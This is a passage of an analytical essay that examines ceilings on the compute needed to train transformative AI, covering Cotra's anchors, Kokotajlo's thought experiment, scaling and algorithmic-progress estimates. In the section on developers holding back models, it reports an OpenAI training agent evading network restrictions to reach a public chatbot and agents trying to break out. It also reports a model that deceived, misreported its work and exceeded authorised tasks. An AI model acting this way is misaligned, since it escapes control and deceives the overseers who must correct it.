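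In principle that is still text, since a remote worker acts through messages, code and commands. But people rarely write down most of the thinking behind their decisions, and a model that acts will meet situations created by its own mistakes, which human records don't cover. The texts are also much longer, since a month of full-time work at four tokens a second is about two million tokens, 200 times the length of the paper. With the 2022 constants, that increase in length multiplies the compute by about 10^15, whereas in Cotra's formula it would multiply the compute by at most 200.

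Developers can avoid much of this by rewarding a model for results instead of training it only to imitate. This kind of reinforcement learning can make a model better at a task while making its writing less like a person's. The scaling law for text then no longer predicts what the model can do, but the ceiling still holds, because a method that needs less compute can only lower the minimum required.

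Recent systems suggest that the methods that need less compute matter a great deal. With the 2022 constants, the tenfold-slower judge could distinguish a pure imitator trained on 5 × 10^26 FLOP from a human after about 260 tokens, or two or three paragraphs. Yet METR has already measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours on software tasks, so that kind of work clearly did not require a model to be indistinguishable from a human.

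Epoch AI turned the Direct Approach into an interactive forecasting model in May 2023, and said that its outputs were not the authors' overall view. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. It also reports that the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with inputs from superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, who took part in a 2022 tournament on existential risks. When asked directly, the superforecasters said 3.75%. They may have rejected the model's compute requirement, or expected obstacles that the model leaves out.

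### What each ceiling takes for granted

| Ceiling | Compute (FLOP) | What has to be true | What could change it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network | 6 × 10^32 to 6 × 10^39, 2020 methods | Ordinary training works at that size | Model size and horizon length |
| Evolution | 10^41, 2020 methods | A search can match natural selection without a very detailed world or extraordinary luck | The environment, luck and savings on natural selection |
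| Human text | About 10^40, 2022 methods | Loss keeps falling along the curve, and text that passes for human is good enough to replace the writer | Length of the text and skill of the judge |

Unlike the other two ceilings, the text ceiling doesn't depend on how many FLOP a synapse is worth. Like the brain-sized network ceiling, it assumes that neural networks will keep improving at sizes far beyond any tried so far. If they stopped improving, both of those ceilings would fail, but the evolution ceiling could still hold, because natural selection produced brains without today's training methods.

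## When more computation does not produce a human-like model

Premise 2 is that developers could train a human-like model at cost C. All the estimates of C start from something that already exists, such as a brain or the text people write. A brain is proof that a system with a worker's abilities is possible and can run on about 20 watts. But it isn't proof that any known training method would find such a system.

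Cotra's formula for training compute holds if ordinary training works at the size of a brain and somebody can supply the experience to train on. It is like an estimate of how many guesses a thief needs to unlock a stolen phone. A six-digit code takes at most a million tries if the phone allows unlimited guesses. But if the phone erases itself after ten wrong guesses, guessing won't find the code, even though the thief knows that it exists and takes a second to enter.

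Most children become capable workers in about twenty years. As Cotra told Filan, people may learn most of what they know and still inherit their efficient way of learning it. If so, giving a network a childhood's worth of experience would not be enough to make it a capable worker.

Some obstacles would raise C, and so raise the ceiling. Others would make C effectively infinite, which would remove the ceiling. Still others would delay the training run without changing how many FLOP it takes.

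### Networks that stop improving with size

Cotra told Filan that her extrapolation relied mainly on measurements of language models with between 100,000 and a billion parameters. GPT-3 extended the trend to 175 billion, and models that handle both images and text followed a similar curve. A human-like model would have about 3 × 10^15 parameters, nearly 20,000 times as many as GPT-3, and the curve might flatten somewhere in between. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who forecasts AI, suggested in the comments on his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) that this may have happened to LSTMs, an older type of network. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that the newer networks would level off within about six orders of magnitude (OOMs).

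If the curve became shallower without going flat, the compute required would rise. If the exponent in DeepMind's curve for Chinchilla fell to half its value, halving the excess loss would take ten thousand times the compute instead of a hundred, and a remaining gap of six orders of magnitude in compute would become twelve. If the curve went flat, C would be infinite for that method.

The computation required can't be infinite for every known method because, as Kokotajlo points out, a developer with unlimited compute could search through network designs until one worked. The question is whether that search would take a feasible amount of compute. Natural selection is the only such search that has succeeded, so the fallback estimate is the evolution ceiling of about 10^41 FLOP, which is subject to the same doubts about luck and simulated environments.

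Levelling off looks less likely now than it did in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced them. It also finds that progress sped up in 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation before answering. However, the trend would still have to hold for nearly four orders of magnitude beyond the effective compute of the largest training run to reach the short-horizon ceiling, and for nearly eleven to reach the long-horizon ceiling.

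### Work that leaves no training data

Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's method treats compute as the only major obstacle, although there are probably others. Developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the key task. He says this last step may be "prohibitively difficult", and that models may never learn some tasks through trial and error.

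Cotra describes how a developer could automate customer service, which is an easy case. The developer would train a model on general text, then on call transcripts, and finally on customers' ratings of its answers. The calls are short and numerous. She guessed that networks trained on such short tasks could automate more than 5% of paid work, or make it much more efficient.

A hospital manager may have to decide whether to close a ward. Few people have made that decision, and the records leave out most of their reasons. The results take years to appear, and nobody finds out what would have happened if the ward had stayed open.

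By Cotra's formula, a human-like model needs about 4 × 10^15 data points. If each data point is a word, and eight billion people say 10,000 words a day, humanity produces enough in about 50 days, though people record almost none of those words. If each data point is a year of experience, humanity would need 500,000 years to supply enough. Training with long horizons therefore has to rely almost entirely on artificial experience.

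Cotra imagines many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes that last several years at human speed. OpenAI tried something similar on a very small scale, where teams of agents played hide-and-seek and developed strategies nobody had taught them. Cotra also suggests having a model work for years of its own time on a theorem or a novel, with a person judging only the result.

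If simulation works, C also includes the computation needed to run the simulated world. That addition may be small, since a human-like model already performs 10^17 FLOP for every second of experience. Simulated colleagues needn't add much either, because each can be another copy of the model that is also being trained. If people have to record the data instead, that takes money and time but no FLOP. C becomes infinite only if some essential part of a worker's job can be neither recorded nor simulated, and even then a transformative model might not need that part.

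Developers can also make scarce data go further. Cotra points out that judging an action may take a much smaller network than performing it, so they could train a small judge on human ratings and use it to score the large model's attempts. By her formula, a judge with a millionth of the parameters needs about 63,000 times less data. Training a judge for a human-like model would still take about 65 billion ratings, or about eight from every person alive. A judge that had already learned from ordinary text would probably need far fewer.

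Karnofsky replies that developers will have powerful incentives and several decades to solve these problems, and that AI products already in use will generate data about how people work with them. But he remains quite unsure. Cotra projects that developers in 2100 could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, yet Karnofsky gives transformative AI only a two in three chance by then. He lowers such estimates because he thinks the burden of proof is on the forecaster, but much of the remaining third must still reflect obstacles other than compute.

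### Training that has to happen in sequence

Filan suggested to Cotra that a training run might take decades even after somebody could afford it. A computer that performs 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 300 years to perform 10^30 FLOP. More chips would shorten the run if they could work on different parts of it at the same time, but they can't if the model has to go through one month of experience before it can learn from the next.

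Cotra replied that training can often run mostly in parallel. A model that needs 100 million data points may do best to process 100,000 at a time, in 1,000 steps. But if the horizon is one year, those 1,000 steps take 1,000 years at human speed. Cotra therefore expected long-horizon training to work only if the model processed thousands of inputs a second instead of a few. A model running 1,000 times faster than a person would finish 1,000 steps in a year and 100,000 steps in a century.

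This obstacle mostly causes delay, because the same number of FLOP takes longer to perform. Developers might use extra compute to save time, for example by processing more attempts in each step, up to the point where the model learns little from additional attempts.

Speeding up the model helps only if its environment speeds up too. A simulated office can run a thousand times faster than a real one, but real customers and bacterial cultures can't be sped up that much. Cotra therefore assumed that people would supply only a tiny share of the data in a long-horizon training run. It would be much harder to train a model for a job it can learn only in the real world.

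The problem shrinks quickly if the horizon is shorter. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI needs to handle tasks lasting a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own improvement. With a one-month horizon, 1,000 steps and a thousandfold speed-up, training would take one month.

Skills learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. Cotra gives the example of arithmetic. The most natural way to add numbers of many lengths is to learn the rules of addition, which also work for numbers longer than any in the training data.

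### Culture and a body

People had brains much like ours tens of thousands of years before anyone kept accounts. A newborn from that time, raised today, could presumably become an accountant, but no adult then could have done the job. Accountancy depends on numerals, writing and law, which took many generations to develop. An estimate based on a single brain therefore leaves out much of what makes a modern worker useful.

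Most of that culture is available as text, and language models start from it. If a model instead had to repeat all the thinking behind it, the computation would be far larger. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10^24 FLOP each, their brains have performed about 10^35 FLOP, or 10^37 with Cotra's penalty for poor design. This estimate is very crude, but it falls within her range for a brain-sized network. Knowledge that people pass on by showing one another, without writing it down, is harder for a model to acquire because it can come only from recordings or experience.

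A body seems less important for remote work. A clerk who handles furniture returns may draw on years of carrying things when a customer says a sofa won't go round the stairs. But blind people and people paralysed from birth do remote jobs, so no single sense or limb is essential, though a model might still need some of them. Developers can add video, or train the model in a simulated body, as OpenAI did in part with a robot hand that handled a Rubik's cube. All this would raise the cost of training, but it's hard to see how it could make the cost infinite.

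### Computation hidden inside neurons

Cotra told Filan that people who think her estimate of the brain's computation is too low usually say that the brain is mysterious and must be doing more than she counts. A brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons can't change the total much unless each neuron does more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse.

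Simulating a neuron's electrical behaviour with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s, according to Kokotajlo, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for a whole brain. That is a hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate. Using this figure would raise every brain-sized ceiling by a factor of about 4,000, taking the short-horizon figure from 6 × 10^32 to about 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

The ceiling would be higher but still finite, because the physical limit on erasing information caps how much the brain can compute. There is also a good chance that the extra detail doesn't matter. Simulating a neuron's electricity may take far more computation than reproducing what the neuron contributes to thought, just as simulating every transistor in a calculator takes far more than adding two numbers.

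Under the Chinchilla rule, the best network size for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is about two trillion parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in Cotra's human-like model. If present models of roughly that size can do long programming tasks, such tasks probably don't require the brain's hidden computation.

### Kokotajlo's trillionfold increase in compute

Each of these obstacles could block a particular way of training a model. Kokotajlo responds to them all by asking what people could build with 2020's ideas and vastly more compute. In his thought experiment, a fairy visits in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and connections to match. DeepMind can then use 10^35 FLOP on a project like AlphaStar, which actually used 10^23 FLOP. He describes five projects that people might attempt within five years.

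| Project | What developers would do | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | Train a brain-sized network on 30,000 video games, then on predicting text, images and video | Skills carry over from games to useful work |
| Amp(GPT-7) | Train a language model with 10^17 parameters, organise many copies into bureaucracies, and select the best over 50,000 generations | The curve doesn't flatten, and there is enough data |
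| Crystal Nights | Breed creatures for intelligence in a simulated world | The search is a million times more efficient than evolution |
| Skunkworks | Vary and test engineering designs in very detailed simulations | Better designs are enough to transform the economy |
| Neuromorph | Build simulated brains from a rough scan, fill in the details at random, and select those that learn | Selection can find the missing details |

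Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that this amount of compute would produce something transformative, and 99% before he adjusts for other people's disagreement. Cotra's distribution gives about 50%. Kokotajlo calculates that even someone who said 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, ten years earlier than Cotra did.

The argument's strength is that the projects would fail for different reasons. If language models stopped improving with more computation, Crystal Nights could still work, and Skunkworks doesn't need anything like a human mind. If the five projects were independent, a 37% chance of success for each would give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. But they aren't independent. If there is a 20% chance of an obstacle that defeats all five, such as the lack of an idea nobody had in 2020, the chance of at least one success is at most 80%.

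Some of the details are also generous. Amp(GPT-7) trains on 10^17 data points. If each were a word, that would be more than everything eight billion people say in three years, so the fairy has to supply data as well as compute. A commenter noticed that the budget for selecting bureaucracies counts each call to the model as one token. At a more realistic thousand tokens per call, that stage alone would take well over 10^37 FLOP unless it used far fewer trials.

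Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection to Neuromorph. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. Shah calculated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worm brains, for one day each, would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost about $3. He argued that if selection could fill in the missing details of a brain, somebody should already have made a convincing simulated worm, and as far as he knew nobody had.

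Kokotajlo answered that he wasn't trying to copy a particular brain, and that worms may be unusually hard to simulate for their size, because their genes can specify each of the 302 neurons individually. Shah replied that even a hundredfold difference would raise the price only to $300. He expected the project to get stuck on questions such as how to connect the neurons and where to attach the inputs. Searching over all possible answers would quickly use up the budget.

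Shah's argument seems stronger here. Neuromorph starts from proof that such a system can exist and relies on more compute to supply the method for building it. The worm is a case that needs little compute, and the method was still missing. Kokotajlo himself thought Neuromorph was the least likely of the five to succeed, though still more likely than not. The objection is much weaker against OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), which scale up methods that already worked.

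If Kokotajlo is right, training the first transformative model would take at most 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods, even if a human-like model would take more. His argument therefore supports this upper bound without depending on premise 2.

### Whether "with 2020 methods" has a clear meaning

It is unclear which methods count as 2020 methods. Researchers discover methods by running experiments, and with a trillion times more compute they would have run different experiments. After five years in the fairy's world, they might know things that nobody knew in the real 2020. Part of Kokotajlo's 90% may therefore come from discoveries that Cotra's definition excludes.

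Effective compute has no finite value when the older method cannot reach the score being compared, however much compute it uses. Suppose a later method needs a tenth of the compute of a 2020 method to score 70 on some test, and a ten-thousandth to score 79. If the 2020 method can never score above 80, no multiple describes the later method's advantage at 90, even though the later method may need little compute to get there.

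This hasn't caused much trouble so far. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, improvements since 2020 have had the same effect as multiplying compute. But the evidence comes from levels of performance that models have already reached, and a human-like model may be past the point where the 2020 curve would have flattened.

Cotra partly allowed for this. She told Filan that she started with a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough and let it fall to 3% by 2100, as breakthroughs made the impossible feasible. In the dated version of the argument, C_h(t) can be infinite for years and become finite after a discovery. There is still a latest date for the first transformative model, but forecasters cannot calculate it from compute growth alone. They can partly avoid this problem by restating the requirement for current methods every few years, which shortens the extrapolation.

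### Learning from less data, over longer tasks

Cotra's case for long horizons is based on models learning much less efficiently than people, which still seems true of training. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 4 × 10^13 tokens, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read, compared with 3,000 years for GPT-3's training data. This is a rough figure because developers often depart from that rule. Even if better methods cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, they may not reduce the data needed at all.

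Models' ability to learn after training looks more promising. In 2020, Cotra thought GPT-3 succeeded mostly at tasks that take a person less than a minute and don't require learning anything new. METR has since measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a later model. A programmer who spends two days on unfamiliar code has to work out how it fits together, and a model that succeeds at the same task must do something similar. This weakens the case that such learning requires training with horizons of months or years.

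Progress on long tasks is clearest where a computer can check the result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post by an AI safety group, describes this for software engineering (SWE), but adds that the tasks AI can complete with 90% reliability are much shorter. Reliability matters a great deal for a whole job. A worker with a 50% chance of completing each task will complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, while one with a 90% chance will do so about a third of the time.

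*Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* argues that unlimited progress is possible only on tasks that are easy to verify, and that abilities trained this way don't carry over to other fields. The recent successes fit the first claim but don't establish the second, since a model that can run a long software project may have learned to plan and notice its own mistakes in ways that help elsewhere. The lack of training environments looks like a much smaller obstacle for software and mathematics than it did in 2020, but there is little evidence that it has shrunk for the hospital manager's decision.

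Learning on the job, or continual learning, remains the least certain. A model can keep notes, and developers can train it further on what it has seen. Kokotajlo's design for Amp(GPT-7) already combined the two, with bureaucracies that wrote notes to their future selves and set aside new data for training. Redwood Research also expects fairly simple improvements in the software around models to make them considerably more useful. A single software project, however large, is only a partial test of whether such methods can replace a year's experience. If they can, C may lie near the short-horizon ceiling. If the ability has to come from training on tasks that last months, C moves up towards the long-horizon figures, and the problem of training in sequence returns.

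## When the first transformative model is not the cheapest

Premise 3 is that the first transformative model anybody builds will be the cheapest one available. The conclusion can still hold if developers use more compute than they need, as long as they don't use more than a human-like model would take. Suppose the cheapest transformative model takes 10^31 FLOP to train and a human-like model takes 10^33, which are roughly Cotra's figures for short horizons. The conclusion then depends on how much of that hundredfold margin developers are likely to use.

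### Why rising budgets favour the cheapest route

A developer limited to 10^30 FLOP can train neither model. If effective compute keeps growing about elevenfold a year, the developer could train the transformative model in about a year and the human-like model almost two years after that. For the human-like model to come first, every developer able to train the transformative model would have to pass it up for those almost two years, although it would be worth a great deal of money. If five companies each had an independent 30% chance per year of training it, the chance that none of them did so over two years would be about 3%. Real companies copy one another and overlook the same things, so the true chance is higher.

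The first transformative model would exceed the ceiling only if developers neglected cheaper models for even longer. A model that needs 10^34 FLOP becomes affordable about a year after the human-like one. If it came first, developers would have passed up the human-like model for about a year and the cheapest transformative model for three.

Budgets don't always rise smoothly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the most a company can spend on one run jumps from $5 billion to $15 billion, a $6 billion route and a $14 billion route become affordable at the same time, and the company may take the more expensive one. But a threefold jump can put the more expensive route first only if it costs less than three times as much as the other, which is a small part of the hundredfold margin.

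### Choosing without knowing the costs

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model takes before training one. Suppose a developer is choosing between the 10^31 FLOP route and one that truly takes 10^34 FLOP, and its estimates of the two have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. The developer will then be wrong about which route takes less compute about one time in seven.

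If a developer chooses the wrong route, its model at 10^31 FLOP will be disappointing, and the developer can then either change course or keep scaling. The first transformative model exceeds the ceiling only if the developer persists to 10^34 FLOP and no rival tries anything better in the meantime.

OpenAI seems to have changed course after GPT-4.5, its very large model from early 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, but its final training run probably used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

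The saving came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Developers had typically used about a hundred times more compute for the first stage, pre-training, than for post-training. Around September 2024, they found better ways to train models to reason before answering. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training matches spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training, so the final run costs about a ninth as much.

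OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Competition therefore pushed OpenAI towards the smaller run, as we would expect from premise 3.

GPT-4.5 still came first. If the threshold for a transformation had been at a level both models reached, the first transformative model would have used about nine times more compute than necessary, even though the more efficient techniques already existed. That excess is about half of the hundredfold margin on a log scale. Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon account for much of the total compute. It thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

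### Training for revenue

A company that sells access to its models has no reason to aim for the least capable model that would transform the economy. Suppose a $1 billion training run would bring in $3 billion and a $10 billion run would bring in $30 billion. A company that can afford either will choose the second, because it earns a profit of $20 billion instead of $2 billion. If $1 billion is the minimum cost of a transformative model, the first one built will then cost ten times the minimum. If a human-like model costs a hundred times the minimum, the ceiling is $100 billion, and the first transformative model is still below it. A company that waited to train a $200 billion model would exceed that ceiling, but it would lose years of sales to less patient competitors.

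Developers can also use more training compute to make a model cheaper to run. By the formula DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla runs, a network a quarter of the best size can reach the same loss if it trains on about 11.5 times as much data. Training then takes 2.9 times as much compute, but each later use takes only a quarter as much. This saves compute overall if running the larger network would have taken more than about two and a half times its training compute, as it easily could for a popular product. Training the smaller network this way raises the ceiling by only about half an order of magnitude.

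### What a first attempt wastes

Training compute for a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached that level. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared the same methods and differed in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

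This rate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. The central rates were fourfold and fivefold a year for two of the Llama families and twentyfold for the third. With statistical error included, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of AI, got a higher figure with a simpler method. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anybody had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of benchmarks. Across the scores, that compute fell at a median rate of 16-fold a year and a weighted average rate of about 60-fold.

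| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, leading models | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

A critic commented on the post that the method seemed unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving the result, but withdrew that claim after MIRI's author reran the analysis without them and got 16- and 44-fold. But newer models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models do more computation when they answer, which the training figures leave out. The author estimates 20-fold a year overall, with an 80%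 interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the same evidence, calls it pretty shoddy, and guesses 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

Even the threefold figure implies that matching the first model to reach a given ability will soon take much less compute than that model used. If the first transformative model took 10^32 FLOP and the requirement fell 20-fold a year, a similar model would take 5 × 10^30 FLOP a year later. This doesn't refute premise 3, because the first developer couldn't have used methods that nobody had discovered yet.

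Comparisons between models released close together are more relevant. MIRI notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week after Grok 3, scored in the same range with roughly a tenth of the compute. Similarly, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released a month after xAI's Grok 4, matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Methods can't have improved that much in a week or a month, so the first developer in each pair probably used five to ten times as much compute as it needed.

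However, Grok 3 may not have been the first model at its level. OpenAI's o1 reached that level earlier and plausibly used less compute, but MIRI had no good estimate of o1's compute and left the model out. If o1 did use less, the model that needed less compute came first.

In the running example, using ten times the necessary compute takes the first transformative model from 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP, still a tenth of the ceiling. The ceiling is much easier to exceed if the human-like model is itself the transformative model that needs the least compute. Using five times the necessary compute would then take the first attempt to 5 × 10^33 FLOP, five times the ceiling. To prevent this, C would have to include an allowance for wasted compute.

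Some of the models that take the least compute to train can't come first, because developers make them by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. If the first transformative model took 10^32 FLOP, a distilled copy might take 3 × 10^30, but nobody could make the copy until the original existed. If the original's compute counts towards the copy, the copy takes 1.03 × 10^32 FLOP, which is more than the original. Premise 3 is plausible only if "the cheapest one available" leaves out models that depend on copying an earlier transformative model.

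### Costs that fall at different rates

A ranking of models by the compute needed to train them with 2020 methods may be out of date by the time anyone can afford to train one. Suppose that, with 2020 methods, one transformative model, an automated researcher, takes 10^31 FLOP to train, a human-like model takes 10^33, and another transformative model, a general office worker, takes 10^34. Suppose also that the compute needed falls by a factor of three every year for the researcher and the human-like model, but by a factor of 20 for the office worker.

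| Model | 2020 methods (FLOP) | Methods four years later (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated researcher | 10^31 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| General office worker | 10^34 | 6 × 10^28 |
| Human-like model | 10^33 | 1.2 × 10^31 |

After four years, the office worker takes the least compute to train. It originally required ten times the 2020 ceiling, but now needs about a two-hundredth as much compute as the human-like model. The inequality still holds within each year, though comparing 2020 compute requirements would suggest otherwise.

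Differences of this size are plausible. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's point that nobody has trained a transformative model, so researchers can't work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one. They improve image classifiers or language models instead, and some of the gains carry over. Compute requirements should therefore fall fastest for routes that resemble existing products. Cotra adds that a transformative model may need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If language and motor control each took half the compute, and language came to need a hundred times less while motor control stayed the same, the total would fall by only about half.

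### Cheap routes that nobody notices

Researchers usually test ideas on small networks, where a good idea can show no benefit. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient with 10^15 FLOP of training and 26 times more efficient with 3 × 10^16. If that trend held at smaller scales, the advantage would disappear at around 10^13 FLOP, and researchers comparing the two designs there would have had no reason to switch.

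Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise concludes that some advances show their value only at scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas look good in small tests but stop helping in large ones. Small tests can therefore lead a developer to discard a good method and spend heavily on a worse one.

If everyone overlooks the 10^31 route and the next most efficient one takes 3 × 10^32, the first transformative model uses 30 times more compute than necessary but still falls below the ceiling. Developers would exceed the ceiling only if they also overlooked the human-like model. That seems unlikely if they can build one by continuing to enlarge familiar kinds of networks, which they are already doing. It is much easier to imagine if a human-like model depends on an idea that only a few people take seriously.

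### Models that developers can afford but hold back

A developer may know the cheapest route and have the money for it, but still not take it. If the 10^31 FLOP model failed its safety tests and a safer version needed ten times as much compute, the first transformative model would take 10^32 FLOP. The law can also rule out cheap routes. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models for distillation. A company that can't lawfully do this may have to pay for a full training run instead.

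Events in 2026 showed that developers don't always go ahead with training they can afford. *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. On 20 September, an agent in another OpenAI training run, which should have been offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had cut off internet access and fixed flaws that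 its own agents found while trying to break out.

A model's greater ability can be part of what makes it unfit for release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint also reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult work, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

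These interruptions were short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after it shelved GPT-6.1. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, the largest affordable run grows by about 10% in two weeks and 40% in seven weeks. To use up a hundredfold margin, every developer who could afford the cheaper model would have to hold back for nearly two years. A long moratorium that all the major developers observed could do that, but a pause by one company mostly gives the others time to train that model first.

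OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after paying to train it. If a developer did the same with a transformative model, the upper limit on its training cost would still apply, because the definition depends on what would happen if many copies were in use. But the transformation would not happen until the developer released that model or a later one, which might have cost more to train.

### Research and failed runs

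Everything so far concerns the final training run, which accounts for only a small part of what developers spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computation for research and development at three companies, using earlier estimates for OpenAI and stock-market filings for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

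| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share that went on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. These shares imply that total spending was between about 4 and 10 times the cost of the final runs, at or below the bottom of Cotra's range of 10 to 100. The comparison is loose because a company's total includes research for future models. Chips also tend to sit idle more during research, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

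Research costs can change which model comes first. Suppose the cheapest transformative model needs a $1 billion final run but $200 billion of research, because its methods are unfamiliar. A human-like model needs a $100 billion final run and $50 billion of research. A developer comparing total costs will build the human-like model for $150 billion rather than the other for $201 billion. The first transformative model is then the human-like one, and the cost of its final run exactly equals the ceiling. The ceiling excludes the $50 billion of research, so C would have to include research costs to give an upper bound on the whole project.

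GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

The cost of the final training run can understate how much a pioneer spends. If the first developer spends $9 billion finding out what works and $1 billion on the final run, a follower might spend only $2 billion on research before an identical $1 billion run, saving 70% overall. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their spending into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle whether it holds.

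Whether a forecast of dates needs to adjust for research spending depends on which budget the forecaster uses. Extrapolating from the size of past final runs already accounts for research, because developers were also paying for research when they did those runs. But a forecaster who starts from a company's entire research and development budget has to divide it by between 4 and 10 to get the money available for a final run. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year, this adjustment makes the forecast date between seven months and a year later.

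## What a ceiling on cost says about the likely cost

Suppose the three premises are true and training a human-like model would take 2 × 10^36 FLOP, the medium-horizon figure. The first transformative model would then need at most that much. It might need 10^36 FLOP, or it might need a million times less, 10^30.

To estimate the likely training compute, a forecaster has to decide how to spread probability over the range below the ceiling. If she thinks every order of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP is equally likely, her median is 10^30 FLOP. If she is sure that nothing below 10^33 FLOP would work, and thinks the remaining orders of magnitude are equally likely, her median is about 3 × 10^34 FLOP, even though the ceiling is the same.

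With a range this wide, the average is much less useful than the median. In the first case, the average is about 4 × 10^34 FLOP, roughly 36,000 times the median, because the highest values dominate it. If there is some chance that no amount of compute would be enough, the average is infinite. Forecasters therefore mostly report medians or work with orders of magnitude.

Ceilings can still help estimate the likely compute. Cotra gives an 80% probability that training a transformative model would take no more compute than the long-horizon estimate, and 90% that it would take no more than the evolution estimate. These fix two points on her probability distribution, but they don't determine how the 80% is spread below the long-horizon estimate, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

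### Cotra's weights

One way to estimate how far the likely cost falls below the ceiling is to extrapolate from what AI can already do. Cotra told Filan that she avoided this because people can't agree on what to measure. Some had told her that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others said that AI had solved vision, hearing, motor control and language, so it was only a couple of years away. She thought a systematic version of this method would give an even wider range than hers.

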